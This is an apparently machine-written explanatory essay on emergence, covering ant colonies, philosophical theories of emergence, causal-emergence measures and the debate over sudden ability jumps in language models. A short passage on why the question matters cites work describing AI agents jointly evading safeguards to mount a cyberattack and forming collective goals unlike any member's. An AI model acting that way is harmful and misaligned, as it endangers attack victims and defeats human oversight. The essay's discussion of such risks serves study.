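# Emergent Capabilities and Emergent Agency: Can Intelligence Arise Unintended from Many Interacting Agents or Institutions?

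## The question and the terms it needs

Emergence occurs when the interaction of parts gives the whole a property or behaviour that the parts lack. Biologists use the word for insect colonies, economists for markets, and computer scientists for large AI models and for groups of AI programs that work together. Much of what they describe has nothing to do with minds. A traffic jam, for example, can travel backwards along a road while every car in it moves forwards. Emergent agency is the narrower and more disputed idea that many interacting parts, such as ants, employees or computer programs, can together form something that has goals and acts on them, although nobody set out to build it. A related claim, which concerns only ability, is that a group can solve problems that none of its members can.

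### An ant colony chooses a nest

Rock ants (*Temnothorax albipennis*) live in colonies of roughly a hundred workers. Ants of this genus nest in fragile places such as hollow acorns and rock crevices, and they often have to move. According to *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants*, a colony can pick the best of several sites. Some ants visit more than one site, so a few well-travelled individuals might be choosing for the whole colony.

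Robinson, Feinerman and Franks (2014), in *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*, ruled out comparison by individual ants. They attached a radio tag to every worker in six colonies, destroyed each colony's nest and offered it a dark new nest, which these ants prefer, and a light one. Automatic doors read the tags and kept any ant that had entered one nest out of the other until the colony had begun to move, so no ant could compare the two from the inside before then.

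With the nests 45 centimetres apart, all three colonies tested moved into the dark nest. With the nests 10 centimetres apart, two of three colonies split between them, but all three split when the doors let ants visit both, so the ban on comparing nests did not cause the splitting. The median time before the move began was 38 minutes with or without the ban. Six colonies is a small sample, and with the nests far apart only eight ants tried to enter both, so the doors changed little in the trials with the clearest outcome.

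An earlier computer model by Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011), in *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, offers an explanation. Each simulated ant has its own standard for an acceptable nest. It assesses each nest it visits with some error, commits if the nest seems to exceed its standard, and otherwise keeps searching, with no memory of where it has been. With the model's settings, an ant accepts the good nest on 76 per cent of visits and the poor one on 24 per cent. If each visit is equally likely to be to either nest, about three in four ants end up committed to the good one. Real ants amplify this difference by leading others to a nest they have accepted. When enough ants are inside, they start to carry the rest of the colony there, and the better nest tends to reach that number first.

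### Four questions

It is tempting to call the colony intelligent, or to call it an agent, on the strength of this result. Doing so runs together four questions:

- Does the whole have an ability that its parts lack?
- Is the whole more capable than its best part?
- Does the whole pursue a goal of its own?
- Did anyone intend this?

For the ants, the answer about ability is a qualified yes. In the experiment, the colony compared two nests although no single ant had done so, and no ant planned the procedure. Single ants can compare nests, as *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* found, so these ants lacked information rather than skill. Whether a colony outdoes its best ant depends on the task. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* cites an experiment in which colonies beat individuals at a hard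 perceptual task and lost to them at an easy one. The colony behaves as though it sought a good nest, but so does each scout, so this behavior gives no reason to credit the colony with a goal distinct from its members'.

A committee that averages its members' forecasts may predict better than any of them and still have no goal of its own, because whoever asked for the forecast supplied the goal. A thermostat, by contrast, has a target but very little intelligence. Workers on strike can close a factory, which none of them could do alone, but List (2021) holds in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that the agency stays with the individual workers.

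A system can have a goal that none of its parts has, even when its designers intended that goal. The actor-critic method, a common design for learning programs, is an example. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward (a numerical score) each action will bring. The critic's task is to predict accurately, while the actor's is to choose actions for which the critic predicts high reward. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that neither component maximises the reward itself, although the pair seems to. Engineers built the pair for that purpose.

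### System, agent, goal and intelligence

A system is a set of interacting parts that an observer treats as one thing. The observer can often choose where to draw the boundary around it. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, who may count the stick as part of their body or their surroundings, depending on what they are doing with it.

A level of description is a choice of variables for describing a system. A biologist can track each ant's position, or record only how many ants are in each nest. Coarse-graining means replacing a detailed description with one that has fewer variables. Weak and strong emergence differ in whether everything true at the coarser level follows, at least in principle, from the finer one.

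An agent is a system that represents its situation and acts to achieve its goals. List divides this into three conditions: the system has states that encode how things are, has states that encode how it would like things to be, and can act on its surroundings based on both. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and walks to the kitchen meets all three. Other definitions are broader. The philosopher Pettit (2023) defines an agent as a system that acts to bring about certain goals, whether fixed or flexible.

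Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on the definition. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) requires an agent to have a model of how its actions lead to outcomes and to adapt when that relationship changes, and a thermostat does neither. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also excludes thermostats, because they only compare the current temperature with a set value and don't assess what matters. But *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) starts from a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. It argues that whether a thermostat meets these conditions depends on where the observer draws the boundary and what the observer counts as a goal or as adjustment. The answer matters little for a thermostat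 but may matter a great deal for a corporation or a group of AI programs, so a claim that such a group is an agent is incomplete until it specifies the boundary and the standard used.

A goal, in the full sense, is an outcome that a system represents and acts to bring about. An as-if goal is weaker: the system reliably produces an outcome, as though it sought it, whether or not anything in the system represents that outcome. As-if goals are easy to attribute. Abel and colleagues note that even a broken thermostat, stuck on a setting of 20 degrees, can be described as having the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. Further tests are therefore needed to separate the interesting cases from the trivial ones.

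Intelligence has no agreed definition. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reviews six candidates, from IQ test scores to the ability to predict, and finds objections to each. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, extracted what a collection of experts' definitions had in common and defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition is the most useful for comparing very different systems.

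The emphasis is on the range of environments. Legg and Hutter illustrate their framework with a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so no program can do better on average than one that always guesses "one". If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up 81 per cent of the time and one head only 18 per cent. The fixed program still guesses "one", while a program that keeps count soon switches to "two". The program that keeps count is more intelligent, although the two do equally well with fair coins.

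In Legg and Hutter's framework the reward comes from the environment, so a tester can set the goal. A committee can therefore count as intelligent without a goal of its own if it is good at reaching goals that other people give it. Collective intelligence, a group's ability to solve problems, does not require the group to have its own goal either. In the strict sense, the group must solve problems better than its best member could alone.

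### What "unintended" can mean

People call an outcome unintended when nobody designed it, nobody foresaw it, or nobody in the group wanted it. An outcome often meets one of these conditions without meeting the others. Nobody designs the footpath that walkers wear across a lawn, but anyone could have predicted it, and most of the walkers are probably glad of it. Nobody wants a rush-hour traffic jam, but the drivers who join it expect it. An engineer may carefully design each rule in a system and still fail to foresee what the rules do in combination.

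The difference affects what anyone can do about the outcome. A regulator can forbid an effect that people foresee and dislike, but needs to monitor for one that nobody foresees. For group agency, the most striking case would be a group that steadily pursues something none of its members wants. The ant colony is far from such a case because its procedure, though undesigned, produces a result that suits the ants.

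Writing on AI often blurs the distinction. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines emergent behaviour as the ability of AI systems to act in ways that their developers or users did not explicitly program or intend. Because modern AI systems learn from data, their developers explicitly program very little of what they do. Read literally, the "explicitly program" part of the definition covers nearly everything such a system does, including what its developers hoped for.

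### Terms from machine learning

In machine learning, a model is a program that has learned from examples how to turn inputs into outputs. A language model takes in text and produces text. A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that determine what output it gives for each input, and training means repeatedly adjusting those numbers to reduce the model's errors.

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and most expensive is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes runs of weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave probability *p* to the word that came next, its loss on that word is −log *p* (using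 the natural logarithm). A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. Researchers report the average over a large body of text, and lower is better.

Later stages often use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward may come from human ratings or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Researchers compare finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard way of scoring.

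A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. It is usually a power law, in which each tenfold increase in a resource multiplies the loss (or the part of it that more resources can remove) by the same fraction. Reinforcement learning on pass-or-fail tasks has no such smooth loss. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a substitute by taking −log of the success rate, counting any rate below 1 per cent as 1 per cent. On that scale the results fit power laws. For the main model tested, the exponent for the number of distinct training tasks is about 0.26. Under a pure power law, this means that ten times as many tasks would cut the substitute loss to about 55 per cent of its previous value. The raw success rate does not follow a power law, because it flattens out as it approaches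 100 per cent, so how regular a model's progress looks depends partly on the measure.

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools, such as a browser or a command line. Developers add software that gives the model memory and access to those tools, and a user typically states the goal in ordinary language. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) distinguishes agents from other systems by whether they choose their actions as they go, in pursuit of a goal. A robot that follows a path fixed in advance is not an agent by this definition. Several AI agents that interact form a multi-agent system.

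### Why the answer matters

If agency can arise from interaction, examining each part separately can miss it. This matters for human institutions partly because of responsibility. An inquiry may find that no employee of a company chose to cause a certain harm, but if the company is itself an agent, as List believes some are, it may still be answerable for that harm.

With AI, testing is also a problem. Miehling and colleagues argue that developers who focus on the abilities of individual models underestimate the abilities and risks of systems of interacting agents. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of a group of AI agents that combine individually harmless abilities to get past safeguards and carry out a cyberattack, even though each agent could pass a safety test on its own. Jørgensen and colleagues also suggest that simple AI systems could inadvertently form a collective agent whose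 goals differ from those of every member.

Collective agency among advanced AI agents was still speculative when *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* appeared in 2025. The paper cited a swarm of simple robots, modelled on termites, that built large structures without central control, but it reported no known cases among advanced AI agents. In two incidents in 2026, AI agents organised themselves without being told to.

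## What emergence means in complex systems

The idea that a whole can differ in kind from its parts is much older than computing. John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic* (1843), noticed that causes do not always combine in the same way. When two forces push an object, the result is the sum of what each would have done alone, but the properties of water are not the sum of those of hydrogen and oxygen. C. D. Broad, in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), called a property of a whole emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of how the parts behave alone and in other combinations. He thought chemical compounds were likely to have such properties. Within a few years quantum mechanics began to explain how atoms bond, and chemistry was no longer a good example of emergence in Broad's sense.

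The physicist Philip Anderson revived the subject without Broad's claim. In "More Is Different" (1972), he accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that a physicist could start from those laws and work out how large systems behave. His main evidence was broken symmetry. The laws of physics are the same at every point in space, yet the atoms of a crystal settle at particular points in a regular lattice, which makes the crystal rigid in a way that no single atom is. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) interpret Anderson's "different" as referring to new coarse-grained variables and the rules that connect them. For instance, an engineer can use water's pressure and density to predict its flow without tracking any molecule.

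Scientists now associate the word "emergence" with many other ideas, including suddenness, unpredictability and self-organisation. In *Emergence*, a survey that covers fields from physics to sociology, McKenzie (2025) defines it by novelty alone, meaning that the whole has a property that its parts lack. For example, graphite and diamond both consist of carbon atoms, but graphite is soft and black while diamond is hard and transparent, because the atoms interact differently. McKenzie notes that nobody has established whether the other features are necessary or sufficient for novelty.

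### Weak and strong emergence

A whole often has properties that its parts lack. Dots on a screen can form a face, though no dot is a face, and few people find this puzzling. The philosopher Mark Bedau described a more interesting class of cases in "Weak Emergence" (1997). A property of a whole is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts, their rules and their starting conditions, but can be found only by simulating their interaction step by step.

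Bedau's main example was the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It runs on an endless grid of square cells, each alive or dead and each with eight neighbours. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. One pattern of five live cells, the glider, reappears every four steps one square further along the diagonal, so it seems to move across the grid even though no cell does. Another five-cell pattern, the R-pentomino, keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles down. That number isn't apparent from the rules, and people found it by running them. There is also a proof that no general shortcut exists. Because the Game of Life can simulate any computer, no single method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually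 die out.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* that the definition of weak emergence leaves open what counts as a simulation. Anyone can also work out the glider's four steps with a pencil, so weak emergence seems to be a matter of degree.

Strong emergence is a much bolder idea, close to Broad's. David Chalmers, in "Strong and Weak Emergence" (2006), called a phenomenon strongly emergent if it arises from lower-level processes but truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from truths about those processes. A being with unlimited computing power could predict how any finite pattern in the Game of Life would develop for as many steps as it liked, but even it could not deduce a strongly emergent property from the parts.

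Chalmers thought consciousness was the only clear case of strong emergence. He argued that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain would still not know what it is like to see red. If so, nature must contain extra laws that connect brain states to experiences. Many philosophers reply that the scientist would lack only a way of thinking about a brain state, not a further fact. The dispute is unresolved. It bears on whether a group could be conscious, but a group can solve problems or pursue goals whichever side is right.

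### The causal exclusion argument

Even if strongly emergent properties exist, it is hard to see what they could do. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed the best-known argument on this point from the late 1980s onwards. Suppose that a headache makes someone reach for an aspirin, and grant four premises:

1. The headache depends on a state of the brain. Whenever that state occurs so does the headache, and the headache cannot change unless the brain does.
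2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The hand's movement, for example, has one in the brain and nerves.
3. The headache is not identical to the brain state, or to any other physical state.
4. No event has two separate sufficient causes, except in rare coincidences, as when two bullets hit a victim at the same moment.

The hand's movement has a sufficient physical cause, and the headache is distinct from that cause. If the headache also caused the movement, the movement would have two sufficient causes, and so would everything else that anyone does because of a headache. Such double causes would be too common to be a coincidence, so the headache causes nothing. Kim added that it cannot even cause a later bad mood, because it could do so only by producing the brain state on which the mood depends, and that brain state has a physical cause of its own.

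This leaves a believer in strong emergence with two unattractive options. They can accept that strongly emergent properties have no effects, or deny that physical causes are always sufficient. The second option implies that particles in the brain sometimes move in ways that even a complete physics would not predict, which nobody has observed.

The argument may rule out too much, because it applies to any property that depends on smaller parts without being identical to them. If it is sound, prices and storms lack causal power just as headaches do. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) describes the consequence as causal power draining away to the lowest level of every system.

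The main reply rejects the fourth premise by defining a cause as whatever made the difference to the effect. Hoel gives the example of a thermostat that reads 20°C. The exact state of every particle in the room is enough to produce that reading, but countless other arrangements would have produced it too. Had the temperature been different, the reading would have been different. The temperature is therefore a cause of the reading. It does not compete with the particles, because their exact state explains what was enough to produce the reading rather than what made the difference to it. Kim's defenders can respond that this only identifies the more useful explanation, and that the particles still produce the reading on their own. In either case, the reply does not support strong emergence, because the temperature follows entirely from the particles.

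Group agency requires only weak emergence. Someone can think that a company pursues a goal no employee has and still agree that everything the company does follows from its employees, their rules and their circumstances. Their claim is that nobody could find the goal by examining the employees one at a time. The idea of difference-making also applies to groups. Suppose a board votes to close a factory and a manager signs the dismissal letters. If another manager would have signed had this one refused, the closure depended on the board's vote and not on who signed.

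### Effective information

Several researchers have tried to quantify these ideas. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his colleagues proposed one approach in 2013, and *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* (2017) develops it. The approach uses effective information, a measure of how far a system's present state determines its next one. To calculate it, an investigator imagines putting the system into each of its states equally often, including rare ones, and works out how much knowing the starting state reduces uncertainty about the next one. The result is measured in bits, where one bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

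Yuan and colleagues illustrate the approach with a system that has four states, here labelled A to D. When the system is in A, B or C, it moves at random among those three, and when it is in D, it stays there. The table gives the probability of each next state.

| Present state | Next: A | Next: B | Next: C | Next: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
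| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If *p* is the probability of a next state given the starting state, and *q* is that next state's average probability over all starting states, then the information from one starting state is the sum of *p* × log₂(*p*/*q*) over the possible next states. Effective information is the average of these sums over all starting states.

Here *q* is 1/4 for every next state. Starting in A raises the probabilities of A, B and C from 1/4 to 1/3 and rules out D, which gives log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. Starting in B or C gives the same value. Starting in D raises the probability of D from 1/4 to 1, which gives log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The average over the four starting states is (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4, or about 0.81 bits.

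Merging A, B and C into a single state gives a coarser system with two states, each of which always leads to itself. Each starting state raises the probability of one next state from 1/2 to 1, so effective information is 1 bit. The simpler description has more effective information than the detailed one, and Hoel calls this causal emergence.

The score can rise because effective information is the maximum possible for a system of that size multiplied by the share of that maximum the system achieves. When four states become two, the maximum falls from 2 bits to 1, but the share rises from about 41 per cent to 100 per cent. The score can also rise without randomness. *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* gives a version in which A, B and C all lead to A with certainty, and the scores are again 0.81 bits and 1 bit. In that version the fine description loses information because different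 starting states lead to the same result.

### Synergy

A different approach starts by comparing the information that parts provide separately with the information they provide together. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Greater than the parts*, explain it with a pair of eyes. Either eye alone can detect an object's colour, so information about colour is redundant. Some information about depth comes only from combining the two views. Information that the parts hold jointly but none holds alone is called synergy.

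The purest example of synergy is the logical operation "exclusive or", or XOR. A lamp that lights up if and only if two fair coins land differently follows this rule. Someone who sees only one coin still has even odds of guessing the lamp's state, so each coin alone gives 0 bits of information about it. Seeing both coins reveals the lamp's state for certain, so together they give 1 bit, all of which is synergy.

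Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, built a criterion for emergence on this idea. They call a feature of a whole system emergent if the parts fully determine it at any moment, but it carries information about the system's future that no single part carries. Stricter versions require that no pair of parts carries that information, or no group of three, and so on. They proved that a system has emergent features if and only if its parts hold synergistic information about its future. An investigator can therefore test for emergence without first guessing which feature to examine.

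Suppose the first switch in a row is set at each step according to whether the number of switches that were on at the previous step was odd or even, while coin tosses set the other switches. The state of the whole row then perfectly predicts the first switch's next setting, although no single switch gives any clue to it. Rosas and colleagues call this downward causation. In another of their examples, an odd number tends to stay odd and an even number even, but the switches are otherwise random. Whether the number is odd or even now helps predict whether it will be odd or even at the next step, but even the state of the entire row doesn't help predict any individual switch. They call this causal decoupling. Neither case conflicts with Kim's premise about physical causes, because the switches together determine whether the number is odd or even.

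Synergy does not imply intelligence. If two bank officers each hold a random string of digits, and the code to a safe can be found only by combining the strings, the pair can open the safe but neither officer can do so alone. The pair is still no more intelligent than its members and has no goal of its own. Researchers who test groups of AI agents for synergy therefore need other evidence to show that a group is intelligent or has goals.

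### What the numbers depend on

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects to how effective information compares levels. In the four-state example, the fine calculation starts the system in each of the four states equally often, so it starts in A, B or C three-quarters of the time. The coarse calculation starts it there only half the time. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, Aaronson argues that the coarse distribution should follow from the fine one. If it does, the coarse description also scores 0.81 bits and the gain disappears. The same applies to other systems, because anyone who knows the exact state can work out the coarse one. The coarse description can therefore never predict the future better than the fine one.

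In *a primer on causal emergence*, Hoel replies that Aaronson's rule would make ordinary causal claims absurd. To measure how strongly a light switch controls a bulb, an investigator would need to know how many atomic arrangements correspond to "up" and how many to "down". Experimenters instead put the switch up half the time and down half the time. This is a good reason to study switches as switches rather than as collections of atoms. But Aaronson's main point still holds, because the extra 0.19 bits come from running a different experiment at each level, not from knowledge that a complete account of the parts would miss.

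The result also depends on how the investigator groups the states. Yuan and colleagues analyze a network of four on-off elements with 1.15 bits of effective information. One way of grouping its states raises the figure to 1.55 bits, and another cuts it to 0.18. Hoel searches for the grouping with the highest score. Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, show that a group in this grouping may still contain states with quite different effects. They compare such a group to total cholesterol, which combines two kinds that may affect the heart in opposite ways, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind goes up. Hoel's formula gives an answer only because it weights all the states in a group equally, and Eberhardt and Lee see no justification for that.

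Synergy similarly depends on what counts as a part. If we instead describe the two coins by how the first one landed and whether the two match, the second fact alone predicts the lamp, so the synergy disappears even though the coins haven't changed. Mediano and colleagues accept this and consider it appropriate, since a theory about wholes and parts should give different results for different parts. The parts of an ant colony are easy to choose, but a company can be divided into employees or departments, and we may find emergence under one division but not the other.

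In his 2025 revision, Hoel concedes that his original theory relied too heavily on effective information, which weights all states equally, and that it identified only one important level in each system. The new version starts from two simpler quantities. A cause is sufficient to the degree that the effect follows when the cause occurs, and necessary to the degree that the effect fails to occur without it. In the four-state system, A leads to B only one time in three, and B can equally well come from C. But if the system starts in A, B or C, it always stays among them, and no other starting state leads there, so the coarse cause of starting in any of the three is both fully sufficient and fully necessary.

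In the revised theory, each level's contribution is whatever it adds to the levels below. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends the theory to every possible grouping of a system's states. A system with eight states has 4,140 groupings. In an example with five states, only five of the 52 groupings add anything, and the most useful one matches the system's obvious structure, which consists of a starting state, a pair of states that forms a cycle and a pair where the system comes to rest.

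Hoel reports that the revised theory finds gains even when the distributions at the two levels match, as Aaronson demanded. In the four-state example, however, part of the gain comes from how the score is scaled. With matching distributions, both levels carry 0.81 bits. One form of the revised score divides this by the maximum, which is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two, so the score rises from 0.41 to 0.81 with no change in the amount of information. The score therefore measures how strongly the states at one level determine each other, which is useful for choosing a description. It does not show that the whole contains anything beyond its parts, and Hoel says that his higher levels are fully reducible.

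All these calculations also assume a complete table of probabilities, which nobody has for a company or a market. The method of Rosas and colleagues can work from observations alone, but then it shows only that a feature helps predict the future, not that it causes anything.

### When a learned ability counts as emergent

Machine-learning researchers often call an ability emergent when large models have it and smaller ones lack it. Krakauer and colleagues object that we can't tell how a model works from a jump in its test score. A computer program may fail every test until someone adds the last missing piece of code and then pass them all, but nobody would call that emergence.

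They distinguish two ways in which order can arise. In a crystal, simple and nearly identical parts produce it through their interaction alone. Brains, economies and language models instead absorb structure from a complicated environment, and learning or evolution adjusts their parts individually. If training has in effect programmed an ability into a model, "learned" describes it well enough. Good performance is therefore not sufficient evidence of emergence in such systems, and researchers must look inside. Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, at least some of which typically hold where the term applies:

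- Adding more parts produces a new internal organisation that allows a simpler description.
- The system changes abruptly, as water does when it freezes, into a form that calls for a new description.
- The system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
- It discovers a small set of building blocks, a kind of internal alphabet, with which it can encode regularities.
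- Abilities that it acquired on one task help it with different tasks.

To call a model's behaviour emergent, Krakauer and colleagues require at a minimum that the model contain coarse-grained variables that explain or predict its behaviour without reference to its individual parameters. One candidate is a model trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, which it had never been shown. Krakauer and colleagues hesitate to call this emergence because another study found that the representation amounted to a large collection of rules of thumb, and because they see only weak evidence that the model relied on it.

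Rock ants arguably meet this standard better. The number of ants in the new nest triggers a colony's move, regardless of which ants they are, so the colony's own behaviour depends on a coarse-grained variable.

Krakauer and colleagues also separate emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence. Engineers designed the calculator to be highly capable, but it cannot adapt its methods to a new kind of problem. They define intelligence as the use of a few coarse-grained ideas to solve a broad range of problems with little effort. Physicists, for example, apply the inverse-square law to gravity, electricity and sound. In 2025 Krakauer and colleagues judged that language models showed emergent capabilities at best, and that emergent intelligence in them was unproven.

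That verdict concerned the models of the time and rests on a demanding definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, with no limit on the effort involved. A large organisation, such as a government department, that handles thousands of different problems by employing a specialist for each could count as highly intelligent under their definition, but Krakauer and colleagues would have reason to call it merely capable.

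## Do language models gain abilities in sudden jumps?

Pretraining loss falls smoothly as language models grow, but scores on particular tasks have sometimes stayed flat across successively larger models and then risen sharply. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* and defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones lack.

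Their examples came from models that are now obsolete. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. For three-digit addition alone, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives accuracies of 1 per cent at 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model answers questions truthfully, DeepMind's Gopher models did no better than chance until the largest, with 280 billion parameters, scored more than 20 per cent above it.

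Wei and colleagues made three claims about such abilities, which are easy to run together:

- The change is sharp. Scores stay near the level of guessing up to some size and then rise well above it.
- The change is unpredictable, in the sense that nobody could have found it by extending the trend from smaller models.
- Nobody trained the model for the task. Its developers trained it to predict text, and testers then put a few solved examples in its input without adjusting its parameters.

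Any of these can be true without the others. Water boils suddenly, but at a known temperature. A chess program may abruptly start winning, which is what its developers trained it to do.

The case for unpredictability drew on Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one solved example, GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed changes. Google then built PaLM without those changes, and it beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

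### How a smooth improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single digits. Suppose that its loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters *N*:

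loss = (*N*/*c*)^*α*, where *c* is a positive constant and *α* a negative one.

Because the loss is −log of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, that probability is

*p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^*α*),

which rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. An exact-match test, however, awards a point only if every token in the answer is right. For an answer of *L* tokens, and if errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a point is

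accuracy ≈ *p*^*L* = exp(−*L*(*N*/*c*)^*α*).

The table shows the effect for an answer of 30 tokens.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

The model in the first row gets four tokens in five right, but its exact-match score is only about 0.1 per cent. According to the formula, each halving of the loss per token replaces that score with its square root, so three halvings raise it to about 4, 19 and then 43 per cent. Under a power law, each halving requires multiplying the model's size by the same factor, so on a graph with a logarithmic scale for size, the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. The average number of wrong tokens, *L*(1 − *p*), declines steadily over the same range.

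A small test exaggerates the effect. A model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will usually score zero on a test of a hundred questions, so it appears to lack the ability. Testing only a few large models has a similar result, because it doesn't show how performance changes at the sizes in between. The 80 per cent score for three-digit addition, for instance, came from a model thirteen times as large as the one that scored 8 per cent.

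Multiple-choice tests can produce jumps even though the answer is a single letter. A model usually gets a point if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. On a question with two options, raising that probability from 49 to 51 per cent changes the score from 0 to 1. If this happens on many questions at about the same model size, the average score jumps.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models of four sizes, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped as model size increased. The improvement became smooth when they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models beat chance on exact match, and that accuracy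 fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts. They acknowledge that the formula wrongly assumes independent errors, but it describes these results fairly well.

Schaeffer and colleagues next examined BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that supplied many of the reported cases. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified there appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-bench uses these metrics, because heavy use would produce a high share even if every jump were real. They ran a more direct test with LaMDA, whose outputs were public. They took tasks on which its multiple-choice score jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities, and the jumps disappeared. Berti and colleagues count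 only three tasks in this test, one of which had shown no jump before the rescoring.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger, but when the researchers counted the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They found a similar jump in networks that classified handwritten characters when they gave credit only if a network classified every character in a set correctly.

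These experiments show that a jump in a score is poor evidence that the model itself changed abruptly. Abrupt changes could still happen, and Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they don't rule them out.

### When only a complete answer will do

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. In their 2022 paper, they warned that exact-match scoring could make steady gains look like emergence, and they found that loss on six BIG-bench tasks improved even while the scores stayed near chance.

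Wei defended all-or-nothing scoring in a later reply to the critics, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and a poor measure of whether the model can add. Berti and colleagues make a similar complaint about token edit distance. If a model gives 2724 as the sum of 4237 and 5487, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000.

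In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises steeply over a short period. Long chains of reasoning are like the hurdle because one wrong step can ruin everything after it. For many real tasks, nobody knows how to divide the work into simpler steps and measure success on each, at least until someone has solved the task.

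According to this reply, the jump matters even if a gradual improvement lies behind it. That is often true for people who rely on a model. A program that is 99 per cent correct may not run at all. A model's average success per step is of little use to a safety tester who wants to know whether it can complete a 30-step cyberattack, except as a warning of what a slightly better model could do. But the jump's practical importance is no reason to think that anything sudden happened inside the model.

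Wei's reply also gives evidence that some jumps remain when the metric changes. In one BIG-bench task, the model converts text from the phonetic alphabet into ordinary spelling. The loss curve for this task bends sharply at a certain model size, even though loss is as smooth a measure as any.

### Thresholds that survive a smoother score

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested saved copies of each throughout training. They plotted scores on twelve benchmarks against pretraining loss instead of model size. Models of different sizes with the same loss got nearly the same scores, so a small model that had trained for longer could match a larger one.

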